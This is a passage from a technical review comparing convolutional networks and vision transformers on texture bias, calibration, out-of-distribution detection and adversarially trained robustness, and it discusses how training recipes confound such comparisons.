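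Twelve of the thirteen networks relied almost entirely on the digit. They scored between 48% and 49% with random digits and at least 99.6% with random photographs. ViT-L/16 scored 52.8% and 95.7%, so it made slight use of the photographs. Attention lets every patch of the digit exchange information with every patch of the photograph, but the transformers still made little use of the photograph. However, the digit alone gives perfect accuracy in training, so a network gains almost nothing by learning the photograph too. The scores are also too close to the extremes to rank the networks.

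### Backgrounds and conflicting cues

The second test used ImageNet-9, which replaces a photograph's background with one from another image of either the same class or a random other class. The accuracy gap between these two versions indicates how much a network relies on the background. Pinto and colleagues also measured shape accuracy on the cue-conflict images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean ImageNet | Background gap (points) | Cue-conflict accuracy |
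|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 (CNN) | 25 | 74.0% | 7.0 | 31.09% |
| BiT-R152x4 (CNN) | 936 | 78.2% | 5.8 | 37.19% |
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 88 | 85.5% | 3.5 | 30.63% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 196 | 86.3% | 3.6 | 35.16% |
| ConvNeXt-XL (CNN) | 348 | 86.6% | 2.9 | 36.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0% | 4.3 | 30.78% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4% | 4.0 | 47.19% |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7% | 4.5 | 26.95% |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8% | 4.5 | 30.08% |

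The ConvNeXts had the smallest background gaps, but they led the transformers by only about a point. Pinto and colleagues also noted that some of the largest BiTs rely on backgrounds no more than the transformers do. This is true of the gap, which leaves out the accuracy lost when any background is swapped in. BiT-R101x3 has the same gap as Swin-L, but its accuracy fell from 94.3% on the original images to 76.7% on random backgrounds, while Swin-L's fell from 98.0% to 88.5%.

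On the cue-conflict images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B differed by two images out of 1,280, and Swin-B did worse than both. The Base-size networks therefore show no sign that attention reduces texture bias, but ViT-L/16 beat the best CNN by 10 points with a third of its parameters. It also beat ConvNeXt-XL, which is more accurate on clean images.

Pinto and colleagues concluded that self-attention alone is not enough to prevent texture bias. Swin's scores support this, since it uses attention and came last. But their results don't show that the families are equal. Going from Base to Large added 16 points for ViT, 5 for ConvNeXt and 3 for Swin. The weak ViT-B/16 probably exaggerates ViT's gain. The ViT's larger effective receptive field may also contribute.

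### Accuracy on shifted images

If using shape made networks robust, ViT-L/16 should lead on images whose texture is missing or changed. It didn't lead on any of the benchmarks that Pinto and colleagues used for shifted images:

| Network | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 59.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 43.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
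| ConvNeXt-L | 64.6% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 64.2% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 61.5% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 66.0% | 61.1% | 52.7% |

ConvNeXt-L beat ViT-L/16 by 4 points on black-and-white drawings, although it had fewer parameters and its cue-conflict accuracy was 12 points lower. ConvNeXt and Swin perform similarly at equal size, with ConvNeXt ahead in five of the six comparisons in the table. Pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two. Without ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B scored 51.7% on ImageNet-R and Swin-B scored 47.2%, each at least 11 points lower than with it.

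How the test images were prepared mattered even more for the BiT networks. In the main tests, Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped all images the same way. When they switched to the settings the software library recommends for each network, the scores of ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin hardly changed, but BiT-R152x4 rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A. That put this older CNN 12 points ahead of ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-A.

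BiT-R101x3 rose from 27.1% to 53.1% on ImageNet-A after the same switch. Bhojanapalli and colleagues and Paul and Chen had disagreed by 15 points about a large ResNet on that benchmark, and image preparation alone could evidently produce a difference of that size. (The discussion in *An Impartial Take* gives the smallest BiT 39.0% on ImageNet-A, but in the accompanying table that is its ImageNet-R score, and the ImageNet-A score is 26.9%.)

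### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins *B<sub>i</sub>* by confidence and averages the mismatch over all *n* images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i)-\text{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

On clean images, Pinto and colleagues found the lowest calibration errors for the two ViTs (1.4% and 1.8%), followed by the ConvNeXts (2.3% to 2.9%), Swin-L (5.5%) and Swin-B (8.4%). On ImageNet-R, the Swins had the lowest errors, about 2%, and ViT-B/16 had an error of 5.2%. The order may have reversed because a network that is underconfident on easy images becomes well calibrated when harder images lower its accuracy to the level of its confidence.

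Vishniakov and colleagues found the opposite order on clean images, with a calibration error of 2.5% for ConvNeXt-B and 4.3% for ViT-B/16. Their ViT had the same architecture but was trained with the newer DeiT III recipe. The ViT's advantage in calibration therefore depends on which pretrained ViT-B/16 is used.

Pinto and colleagues also measured whether the networks were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. On ImageNet-R, only Swin-L was, scoring +37 on a scale from −100 to 100, while the others scored between −46 and −19. With the library's image settings, Swin-L's score dropped to −25, although its accuracy stayed at 64%. The score can't distinguish the two families because it changes this much with the cropping.

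### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection is a different task from out-of-distribution robustness. The network has to flag images that belong to none of its classes. Pinto and colleagues mixed 2,000 such images, from a set called ImageNet-O, with 10,000 ordinary ImageNet images. They flagged an image when the network's uncertainty about it exceeded a threshold. Two summary metrics cover all possible thresholds:

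- **AUROC** is the area under the curve that plots the share of unfamiliar images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged by mistake. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.
- **AUPR** is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, against the share of unfamiliar images flagged.

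Precision depends on the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar images. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the unfamiliar images and 10% of the familiar ones. With 2,000 unfamiliar and 10,000 familiar images, it makes 1,600 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 62%. With 10,000 of each, its precision is 89%. AUROC is the same in both cases, but AUPR changes because it is computed from precision. AUPR also changes if the tester treats the familiar images as the ones to find.

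| Network | AUROC | AUPR, finding unfamiliar images | AUPR, finding familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 65.2% | 23.3% | 90.2% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 80.1% | 44.3% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% | 36.8% | 95.3% |
| Swin-L | 87.8% | 62.5% | 96.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 90.0% | 68.5% | 97.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.6% | 64.6% | 97.9% |

ViT-L/16 narrowly wins on AUROC and also leads on AUPR for finding familiar images, while ConvNeXt-XL wins by 4 points on AUPR for finding unfamiliar images. The choice of metric also changes how large the differences look. BiT-R50x1 trails ViT-L/16 by 41 points on AUPR for unfamiliar images, but by 8 on AUPR for familiar images, where guessing already gives 83%. Paul and Chen were among those who had used AUPR for unfamiliar images to report a dramatic advantage for transformers.

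Pinto and colleagues recommend AUROC when there is no reason to treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other. That is sensible for comparing architectures, although someone who expects few unfamiliar images and for whom every false alarm matters has good reason to look at precision. On AUROC, ViT-L/16 still has a large lead of 25 points over the smallest BiT, but ConvNeXt-XL closes nearly all of that gap without attention.

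### Shape bias at equal ImageNet accuracy

Vishniakov and colleagues compared a more closely matched pair, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. Both have just under 90 million parameters and reach 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. They also compared versions trained with CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to match pictures with their captions. A CLIP network classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose text representation is closest to the picture's. With this method, ConvNeXt-B reached 66.3% and ViT-B/16 reached 67.0%. The table shows the shape bias of these networks and of other sizes.

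| Training | Network | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ConvNeXt | 31.6% | 33.3% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Supervised | ViT | 35.0% | 39.8% | 51.3% | 57.1% |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt | – | 45.9% | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| CLIP | ViT | – | 46.4% | 53.9% | 58.5% |

With supervised training, the ViT had more shape bias at every size, and its lead grew from 3 points to 16. This agrees with the high score of ViT-L/16 in Pinto and colleagues' test. The Huge ViT has 632 million parameters and the Huge ConvNeXt has 350 million, but the Large ViT, with 304 million, also led the Huge ConvNeXt by 10 points.

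With CLIP training, ViT's lead in shape bias shrank to half a point at Base size and reversed in the larger networks. The Huge ConvNeXt led by 8.5 points with little more than half the parameters. The larger CLIP networks were trained on about two billion captioned images and the Base ones on 400 million, so comparing Base with Large doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data. Vishniakov and colleagues couldn't control the number or quality of each network's training images. Even so, a convolutional network evidently can have as much shape bias as a ViT, and training influences which of them has more.

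Vishniakov and colleagues also used ImageNet-X, which annotates how each ImageNet photograph differs from the typical view of its class, for instance in pose, lighting or texture. Unusual texture raised the error rate of all four Base networks more than any other factor, so the ViT was still sensitive to unusual texture despite its stronger shape bias.

### Newer backbones

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of 326 released networks. One comparison left out CNN designs from before 2020 and matched the remaining CNNs with transformers whose parameter counts differed from theirs by less than a million. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy on clean images. Shape bias averaged 29% for the CNNs and 32% for the transformers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

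The transformers kept more of their accuracy on corrupted images (69% against 62%) and on drawings, stylised images and similar sets (62% against 54%). Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could control less here than in their other comparisons, and the CNN group includes many RegNets and EfficientNets as well as ConvNeXts. A difference of 3 points in shape bias is a poor explanation for the transformers' lead in robustness. Adversarial training had a much larger effect on shape bias, raising the average from 29% to 72% in the same study.

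They also tested networks with self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. The robustness columns give the share of clean accuracy that each network kept:

| Network | Type | Clean ImageNet | Corrupted images | Other image styles | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | CNN, self-supervised | 87% | 79% | 82% | 40% |
| EVA-02-B/14 | transformer, self-supervised | 88% | 81% | 86% | 34% |
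| Hiera-B-Plus | transformer, self-supervised | 85% | 78% | 74% | 43% |
| DINOv2-B | transformer, self-supervised | 85% | 79% | 79% | 49% |
| ViT-B/16 with MAE | transformer, self-supervised | 84% | 71% | 58% | 36% |
| SwinV2-B | transformer, supervised | 86% | 81% | 81% | 41% |

The CNN is in the middle of the range for shape bias and near the top for robustness. EVA-02 has the lowest shape bias of the six and the best robustness to other image styles. These networks differ in pretraining data and fine-tuning, so the table can't isolate the effect of architecture, but it provides no evidence that a current CNN depends on texture more than current transformers do.

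### Testing shape and texture separately

Some of the remaining difference may come from the cue-conflict test itself. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the test's images. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't tell which texture an image is supposed to have, a network's failure to name it is weak evidence about whether the network relies on shape or texture.

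Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict test with one built from 6,000 images in which either the shape or the texture is clear. A network scored 1 if it ranked the correct label first among all its answers, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on. Swin was more sensitive to shape than ViT on this test, although the cue-conflict images had suggested the reverse. They did not compare CNNs with transformers directly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as small parts of an outline. Modern training or a modern architecture (they name ConvNeXt and ViTs) substantially reduced this reliance.

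*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) tests the same networks on cue-conflict images and on images reduced to one cue. ViT-L/16 had the higher shape bias on cue-conflict images, as usual, at 54.4% against 34.8% for ConvNeXt-L. On single-cue images, ConvNeXt-L was more accurate with both shape (83.8% against 79.5%) and texture (96.9% against 92.6%). The two networks' scores for the balance between the cues, on a scale from 0 to 1, were nearly the same, at 0.563 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.561 for ViT-L/16.

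ConvNeXt-L can therefore recognise objects by shape at least as well as ViT-L/16. The remaining difference is in whether a model follows shape or texture when they conflict, and it appears mainly between ConvNeXt and supervised ViTs with attention over the whole image. Photographs rarely contain such conflicts, for example a cat with an elephant's skin, which may be why ViT-L/16's preference for shape did not make it more accurate than ConvNeXt-L on any of Pinto and colleagues' shifted benchmarks.

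## Adversarial training of modern networks on ImageNet

Pinto and colleagues compared networks without adversarial training, and most of the networks in the 2021 attack tests had none either. Comparisons of such networks use perturbation radii far below the standard 4/255 and are a poor guide to how the same architectures perform after adversarial training.

### How adversarial training changes the order

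Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 networks, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation radius at which an attack succeeds, and they plotted the share of images each network still classifies correctly as the radius grows. They attributed the conflicting reports about transformers to the choice of radius, since each study had tested only one or a few radii.

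Among the ordinarily trained networks, plain ViTs held out best as the radius grew, while Swin-B lost accuracy quickly despite its higher clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues then trained several architectures adversarially at 4/255, with three PGD steps per image:

| Adversarially trained network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
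| ViT-S | 21 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 83 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 84 | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 187 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

After adversarial training, ViT-B trails Swin-B by 7.6 points and ConvNeXt-B by 7.1. Shao and colleagues had found plain ViTs far more robust than Swin when they attacked undefended networks with perturbations of a quarter of a grey level. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions about undefended networks to normal training.

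A likely reason is that ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers on clean images, so how far an image can be perturbed before the answer changes is a by-product. Adversarial training optimizes for that distance, and the score depends on how well a network can fit attacked images.

### Two recipes for defended transformers

Bai and colleagues had used a separate recipe for each family in 2021. Other groups then looked for better ways to train transformers.

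Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, argued that adversarial training needs its own recipe. They used only weak augmentation, raised the attack radius gradually at the start and applied a large weight decay. Their preferred network was XCiT, a transformer whose attention relates feature channels to one another instead of patches. Its small version reached 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 37.9% for ViT-S. Although the study aimed to find a good transformer, a CNN did better than both, with ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt, reaching 44.4%.

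Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, studied clean pretraining, augmentation and training length for ViTs on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They concluded that longer training doesn't improve robustness, but in the next study, which used the full ImageNet, it did for every network.

### ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T on one recipe

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, gave vision transformers and convolutional networks the same adversarial training. They started from networks that already classified clean ImageNet images well, which let even small networks train on adversarial images with RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing. Training a ConvNeXt with the same augmentation from random initial weights failed.

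They trained all their networks with AdamW, a radius of 4/255 and two steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. They compared ViT-S (22 million parameters) with ConvNeXt-T (29 million), which need about the same computation, and built a second version of each with a convolutional stem. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000 images. Each row adds one change to the row above.

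| Adversarial training | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S, convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops, 50 passes | 31.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Start from a clean-trained network | 39.1% | 41.6% | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 300 passes | 44.0% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 49.5% |

The three training changes together added 12.2 points to the plain ViT-S and 11.5 to the plain ConvNeXt-T. The final gap between the two was 4.6 points, or 1.4 with convolutional stems. The gap also depends on which training changes are applied. When both models had convolutional stems, started from weights trained on clean images, and used only random crops as augmentation, the ViT led by 2.1 points. Adding heavy augmentation helped the ConvNeXt immediately, but the ViT benefited only with longer training.

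The last 1.4 points amount to 69 images out of 5,000, and choices unrelated to whether a model is a transformer or a convolutional network change the scores by similar amounts. Training with three attack steps instead of two added 0.7 points to the ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem. Testing at 288 pixels instead of 224 added 1.3 points to that model and 1.2 to the matching ViT.

Weight decay mattered far more. Singh and colleagues write that varying it around their default has no impact, but their own results contradict this at the larger value. When they raised it from 0.05 to 0.5 in the 50-pass setting, the ViT with a convolutional stem fell from 44.0% to 37.2% and the ConvNeXt fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, which left the ViT almost 10 points ahead. A researcher who copied a large weight decay from a transformer recipe could easily conclude that attention makes networks robust.

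The study also included Isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps the ViT's layout of 16-pixel patches and identical blocks but replaces attention with depth-wise convolutions. With patch stems, it scored about the same as ViT-S at the start (31.7% against 31.8%) and at the end (44.2% against 44.0%). ConvNeXt-T, which shrinks its feature maps in stages, beat both by more than 4 points. With convolutional stems, the ViT led the isotropic network by 2.2 points. In this comparison, the overall layout mattered more than the choice between attention and convolution, although ConvNeXt-T is somewhat larger and the clean starting weights came from different training recipes.

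### Attacks absent from training

A limit on each pixel is only one way to define a small change. Singh and colleagues also tested attacks that limit the Euclidean length (ℓ2) or the sum (ℓ1) of all the changes δ:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le 2,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|\le 75$$

A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values. An attacker can spread the ℓ1 budget evenly, changing each value by about an eighth of a grey level, or use it all to switch 75 values from zero to full brightness. Training against the usual attack, which can change every pixel but only slightly, does not directly prepare a network for such concentrated changes.

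| Network after the full recipe | Usual attack (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
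| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

With patch stems, the two small networks are nearly equal on the unseen attacks. The convolutional stem adds 10 to 13 points to each, and the ViT then leads by about 2 points. At Base size its lead grows to 7 points on ℓ2 and 9 on ℓ1, although it is slightly behind on the attack used in training. The Base-size lead is the study's best evidence for an advantage of the ViT, but the advantage does not necessarily come from attention. The isotropic CNN, which has no attention, has the highest ℓ1 score of the small networks, and Singh and colleagues did not train one at Base size.

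They also retested the 2021 pair, in which a ResNet-50 with the smooth activation function GELU had matched DeiT-S. Under the kind of attack used in training, the two were still close, with accuracies of 35.5% and 36.6%. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ResNet's accuracy was 18.2% and the transformer's was 41.4%, and under ℓ1 attacks they were 3.9% and 21.8%. The well-known tie therefore doesn't extend to the other two kinds of attack. Not all CNNs share the ResNet's weakness, since the ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained reached 45.3% under ℓ2 attacks and 21.8% under ℓ1 attacks.

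### Convolutional stems against the frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues argued that putting convolutional blocks in front of a transformer brings back high-frequency features and makes the transformer easier to attack. But Singh and colleagues found that a convolutional stem made ViT-S more robust at every stage of the recipe, by 2.6 to 5.2 points. The stem has four convolutions that each halve the resolution, and it increases computation by 8%. ConvNeXt-T gained at most 1 point against the usual attack, and most of its benefit was against unseen attacks.

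Singh and colleagues tried several stems on ConvNeXt-T to find out what improves robustness. Replacing the 4×4 patches with overlapping 7×7 filters barely changed accuracy under the ℓ2 attack (38.4%, against 38.1% with patches), so overlap alone isn't the reason. With two-layer stems, ℓ2 accuracy rose as the first filters got smaller, from 38.8% with 7×7 filters to 44.2% with 5×5 and 47.8% with 3×3, while accuracy under the usual attack stayed between 46.2% and 47.6%. On the frequency explanation, one would expect several small filters working at nearly full resolution to make fine detail easier to exploit. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps.

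Both results could still be true, because Shao and colleagues attacked undefended networks at smaller radii and used whole ResNet layers in their hybrid. A convolutional stem could learn which fine detail to discard under adversarial training, while ordinary training gives it little reason to do so. Neither study tested this, which would require attacking the same stems before and after adversarial training. Even so, the 2021 claim can't be a general rule about convolution and robustness.

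The benefit of a convolutional stem also depends on the model. At Base size, after 50 epochs of training, it raised the ViT's robust accuracy under the usual attack by 2.6 points but did not improve ConvNeXt's. When Singh and colleagues replaced the convolutional stem of InternImage, a recent CNN, with a patch stem, the model lost no robustness to the usual attack and just over a point on each unseen attack. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that patch stems made their CNNs more robust to corrupted images.

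### Recipe against family

The table lists networks with standard stems that were adversarially trained at 4/255 and have published AutoAttack scores on the ImageNet validation set. Different groups have trained the same architectures, so comparing their scores shows how much training alone can change a network's robustness.

| Architecture | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
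| ViT-S | 36.6% | 44.0% | 7.4 points |
| ViT-B | 34.4% | 53.5% | 19.1 points |
| Swin-B | 38.3% | 56.2% | 17.9 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 44.4% | 48.6% | 4.2 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% | 55.8% | 1.5 points |

The two lowest Base-size scores come from networks that Mo and colleagues published. The highest scores for ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are within 2.7 points of one another, whereas the best and worst recipes for the same transformer differ by 18 or 19 points. ConvNeXt scores vary less, partly because fewer groups had trained these networks and those groups used good recipes from the start, and perhaps also because the networks are easier to train.

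Liu and colleagues measured the effect of training more directly by adding one technique at a time for Swin-S. Without extra techniques it reached 48.7%. RandAugment raised this to 49.7%, Mixup to 54.9%, label smoothing to 55.4%, and averaging the weights over the course of training to 55.6%. Together these additions brought 6.9 points, while Swin-S led a ConvNeXt of the same size by 1.3 points. Starting from pretrained weights can lower the result. ViT-B reached 49.7% from a random start and 42.8% when it started from CLIP's image network.

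Liu and colleagues claim in their introduction that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs, which is true if the CNN is a ResNet. Their results section instead calls CNNs competitive with transformers, "albeit slightly worse", and credits patch inputs, large kernels and fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not vary these features separately, and the experiments with stems suggest that patch inputs are not a cause of adversarial robustness. Their evidence that Swin is the best architecture is also weak, because they attacked only 1,000 images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks on 5,000 images for *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, and Swin-L's lead fell from 2.2 points to 1.1.

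### Frequency bias before and after adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also measured how much fine detail each network needs. They passed an image through a low-pass filter, widened the filter step by step and noted the narrowest bandwidth *f<sub>c</sub>* at which the network still gave the right answer. The frequency bias is the average over the *N′* images that the network classifies correctly without a filter:

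$$f_{bias}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i)$$

A low value means that coarse structure is usually enough.

| Network | Bias, ordinary training | Bias, adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 34.1% |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 | 49.7% |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.1 | 22.5 | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 28.1 | 21.6 | 57.3% |
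| Swin-L | 24.9 | 20.8 | 62.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the bias of every network by 3 to 9 points. This supports one part of the frequency explanation, that networks resistant to attacks rely more on coarse structure. But the training caused this shift in both CNNs and transformers. Before adversarial training, the three Base-size networks had almost the same bias, so attention had not given ViT-B a visibly stronger preference for low frequencies than a modern CNN had.

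The bias also does not indicate how robust an adversarially trained network is. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B ended with nearly equal biases, but ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy was 23 points higher. ViT-B had a lower bias than ConvNeXt-B, and its robust accuracy was 7 points lower. Larger and newer networks evidently gain robustness in some way that the bias does not reflect.

### The price on images without an attacker

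Coarse structure helps with some unusual images more than others. Liu and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-L after ordinary training without extra data and after adversarial training. Adversarial training raised accuracy on drawings and other renditions, where texture is missing or misleading, from 53.5% to 59.4% on ImageNet-R and from 40.1% to 45.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.3% to 78.1% and on ImageNet-A's photographs of hard scenes from 41.3% to 14.1%. It also raised the error on ImageNet-C's corrupted images from 44.6 to 59.3.

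Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's average accuracy across ten test sets, three of which contain ordinary photographs, from 51.0% to 44.4%. Plain ViTs seemed to be an exception, since ViT-B rose from 35.8% to 39.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial images work as data augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions. That is plausible, but their normally trained ViT-B was weak, with a clean accuracy of 75.8%. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k averaged 51.9%, far above the adversarially trained one.

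Without adversarial training, the best average was the same for convolutional networks and transformers. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L both averaged 57.4%, and Swin-L averaged 56.9%.

### The RobustBench ranking in 2026

In May 2026, Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models had 30 entries for ImageNet at 4/255. The table shows the best entry for each main architecture, with its place in the list.

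| Place | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 8 | Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| 12 | ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2, a redesigned ResNet | 73.44% | 48.94% |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |

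Swin-L models hold the first three places, but the best one leads the best ConvNeXt-L by only 60 images out of 5,000. At Base size, the two families differ by one image. Both leaders have nearly 190 million parameters, and in each family the larger version is more robust. The old ResNet-50 trails by about 25 points, partly because of its size and training recipe. Comparisons that use it to represent CNNs therefore still make transformers look far better.

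The list reflects the state of the field in 2024, because it includes no paper from 2025 or 2026. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed that March, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects. The list also omits the strongest published result, a plain "giant" ViT from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). The model was trained with the paper's *AdvXL* method on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned pictures from the web. It beat the earlier records by 11.4 points on the usual attack, 14.2 on ℓ2 and 12.9 on ℓ1. If the earlier record on the usual attack was the 59.56% that Croce and colleagues list for the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues, the new one is about 71%.

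That network is a transformer without windows or stages, the design that performed worst of the three modern designs at Base size. It also had far more parameters than the Base networks and was trained on several hundred times as many images as ImageNet contains. Training a ConvNeXt of similar size on the same images with the same attack would show whether attention contributed to the record.

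## What an architecture comparison has to hold fixed

Most results in this literature, including the giant ViT's record at 4/255, come from networks that differ in more than their architecture. Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways, and they disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

### What each design can answer

Shao and colleagues compared public checkpoints, so their results show which of the available networks is the most robust. They preferred networks already tuned by their designers because a common training setting might suit some models better than others. Their results are useful to someone choosing a network to download, but they apply to those particular checkpoints and can change with the next release.

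Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies compared networks that differed in size and training recipe, and did little to measure how much each difference mattered. They tried to train the transformer and the convolutional network with the same recipe, to find out what the architecture adds under that recipe.

Pinto and colleagues compared each family at its best, which shows what a user can obtain. As an example of how a shared training recipe can hurt a model, they cited DeiT-S trained for 100 epochs, whose clean accuracy was 3 points lower than after 300 epochs. However, the transformer kept its out-of-distribution lead in the 300-epoch runs of Bai and colleagues, so the short schedule did not cause that lead.

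In practice, a comparison of each family at its best also uses public checkpoints, and differs from an ordinary checkpoint comparison only in how hard someone has looked for strong ones. The unusually weak ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues used was probably not its family's best. A family that many groups have tuned for years also has an advantage over a newer one.

Claims of shared training also need checking. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (Rahman and Lee, 2023) describes a "unified training setup" for 58 models, but Rahman and Lee name eight CNNs and transformers that they trained themselves and used pretrained weights for nearly all the others. Clean accuracy ranged from 59.9% to 87.8% among the CNNs alone. The networks they trained shared an initial learning rate of 0.01, twenty times the rate that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S, so even this shared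 recipe may have suited one family badly.

### Confounds and consequences

A training recipe is a confound when it differs between two networks for reasons unrelated to their design. For example, a ResNet-50 checkpoint from 2015 was trained without CutMix because CutMix did not exist yet. If that checkpoint is compared with a transformer trained with CutMix, any robustness due to CutMix looks like a property of the transformer architecture.

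The training recipe can also depend on the architecture. DeiT-S overfits without strong augmentation, so anyone who chooses DeiT-S will also choose strong augmentation, which accounts for some of its robustness. Comparing architectures under a fixed recipe measures the direct effect of the architecture, with other factors held constant. Someone deciding which network to train may care more about the total effect, which includes everything that follows from the choice of architecture.

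However, a training technique that one family needs may also work for the other. CutMix, for example, also protected ResNet-50 against the patch attack. Testing the technique on the other family shows whether it is specific to one architecture. If it works there, the first family's advantage came from customary training choices. If training collapses, as it did when Bai and colleagues used AdamW to train ResNet-50 adversarially, the technique is specific to one architecture, at least until someone makes it work with the other.

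### Interaction

Architecture and recipe interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The scores in this table are invented:

| Robust accuracy | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40% | 30% |
| Transformer | 31% | 43% |

With recipe A, the CNN leads by 9 points. With recipe B, the transformer leads by 13. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two architecture effects:

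$$(43-30)-(31-40)=13-(-9)=22 \text{ points}$$

A researcher who trains both networks with recipe A will reach the opposite conclusion from one who trains both with recipe B, even though both experiments are properly controlled. The two recipes would give the same lead if switching from A to B changed both networks' scores by the same amount, making the interaction zero. Comparing each network at its best gives the transformer a lead of 3 points (43% against 40%). Someone who compares downloaded checkpoints could get any of the four pairings, with a transformer lead of −9, 1, 3 or 13 points.

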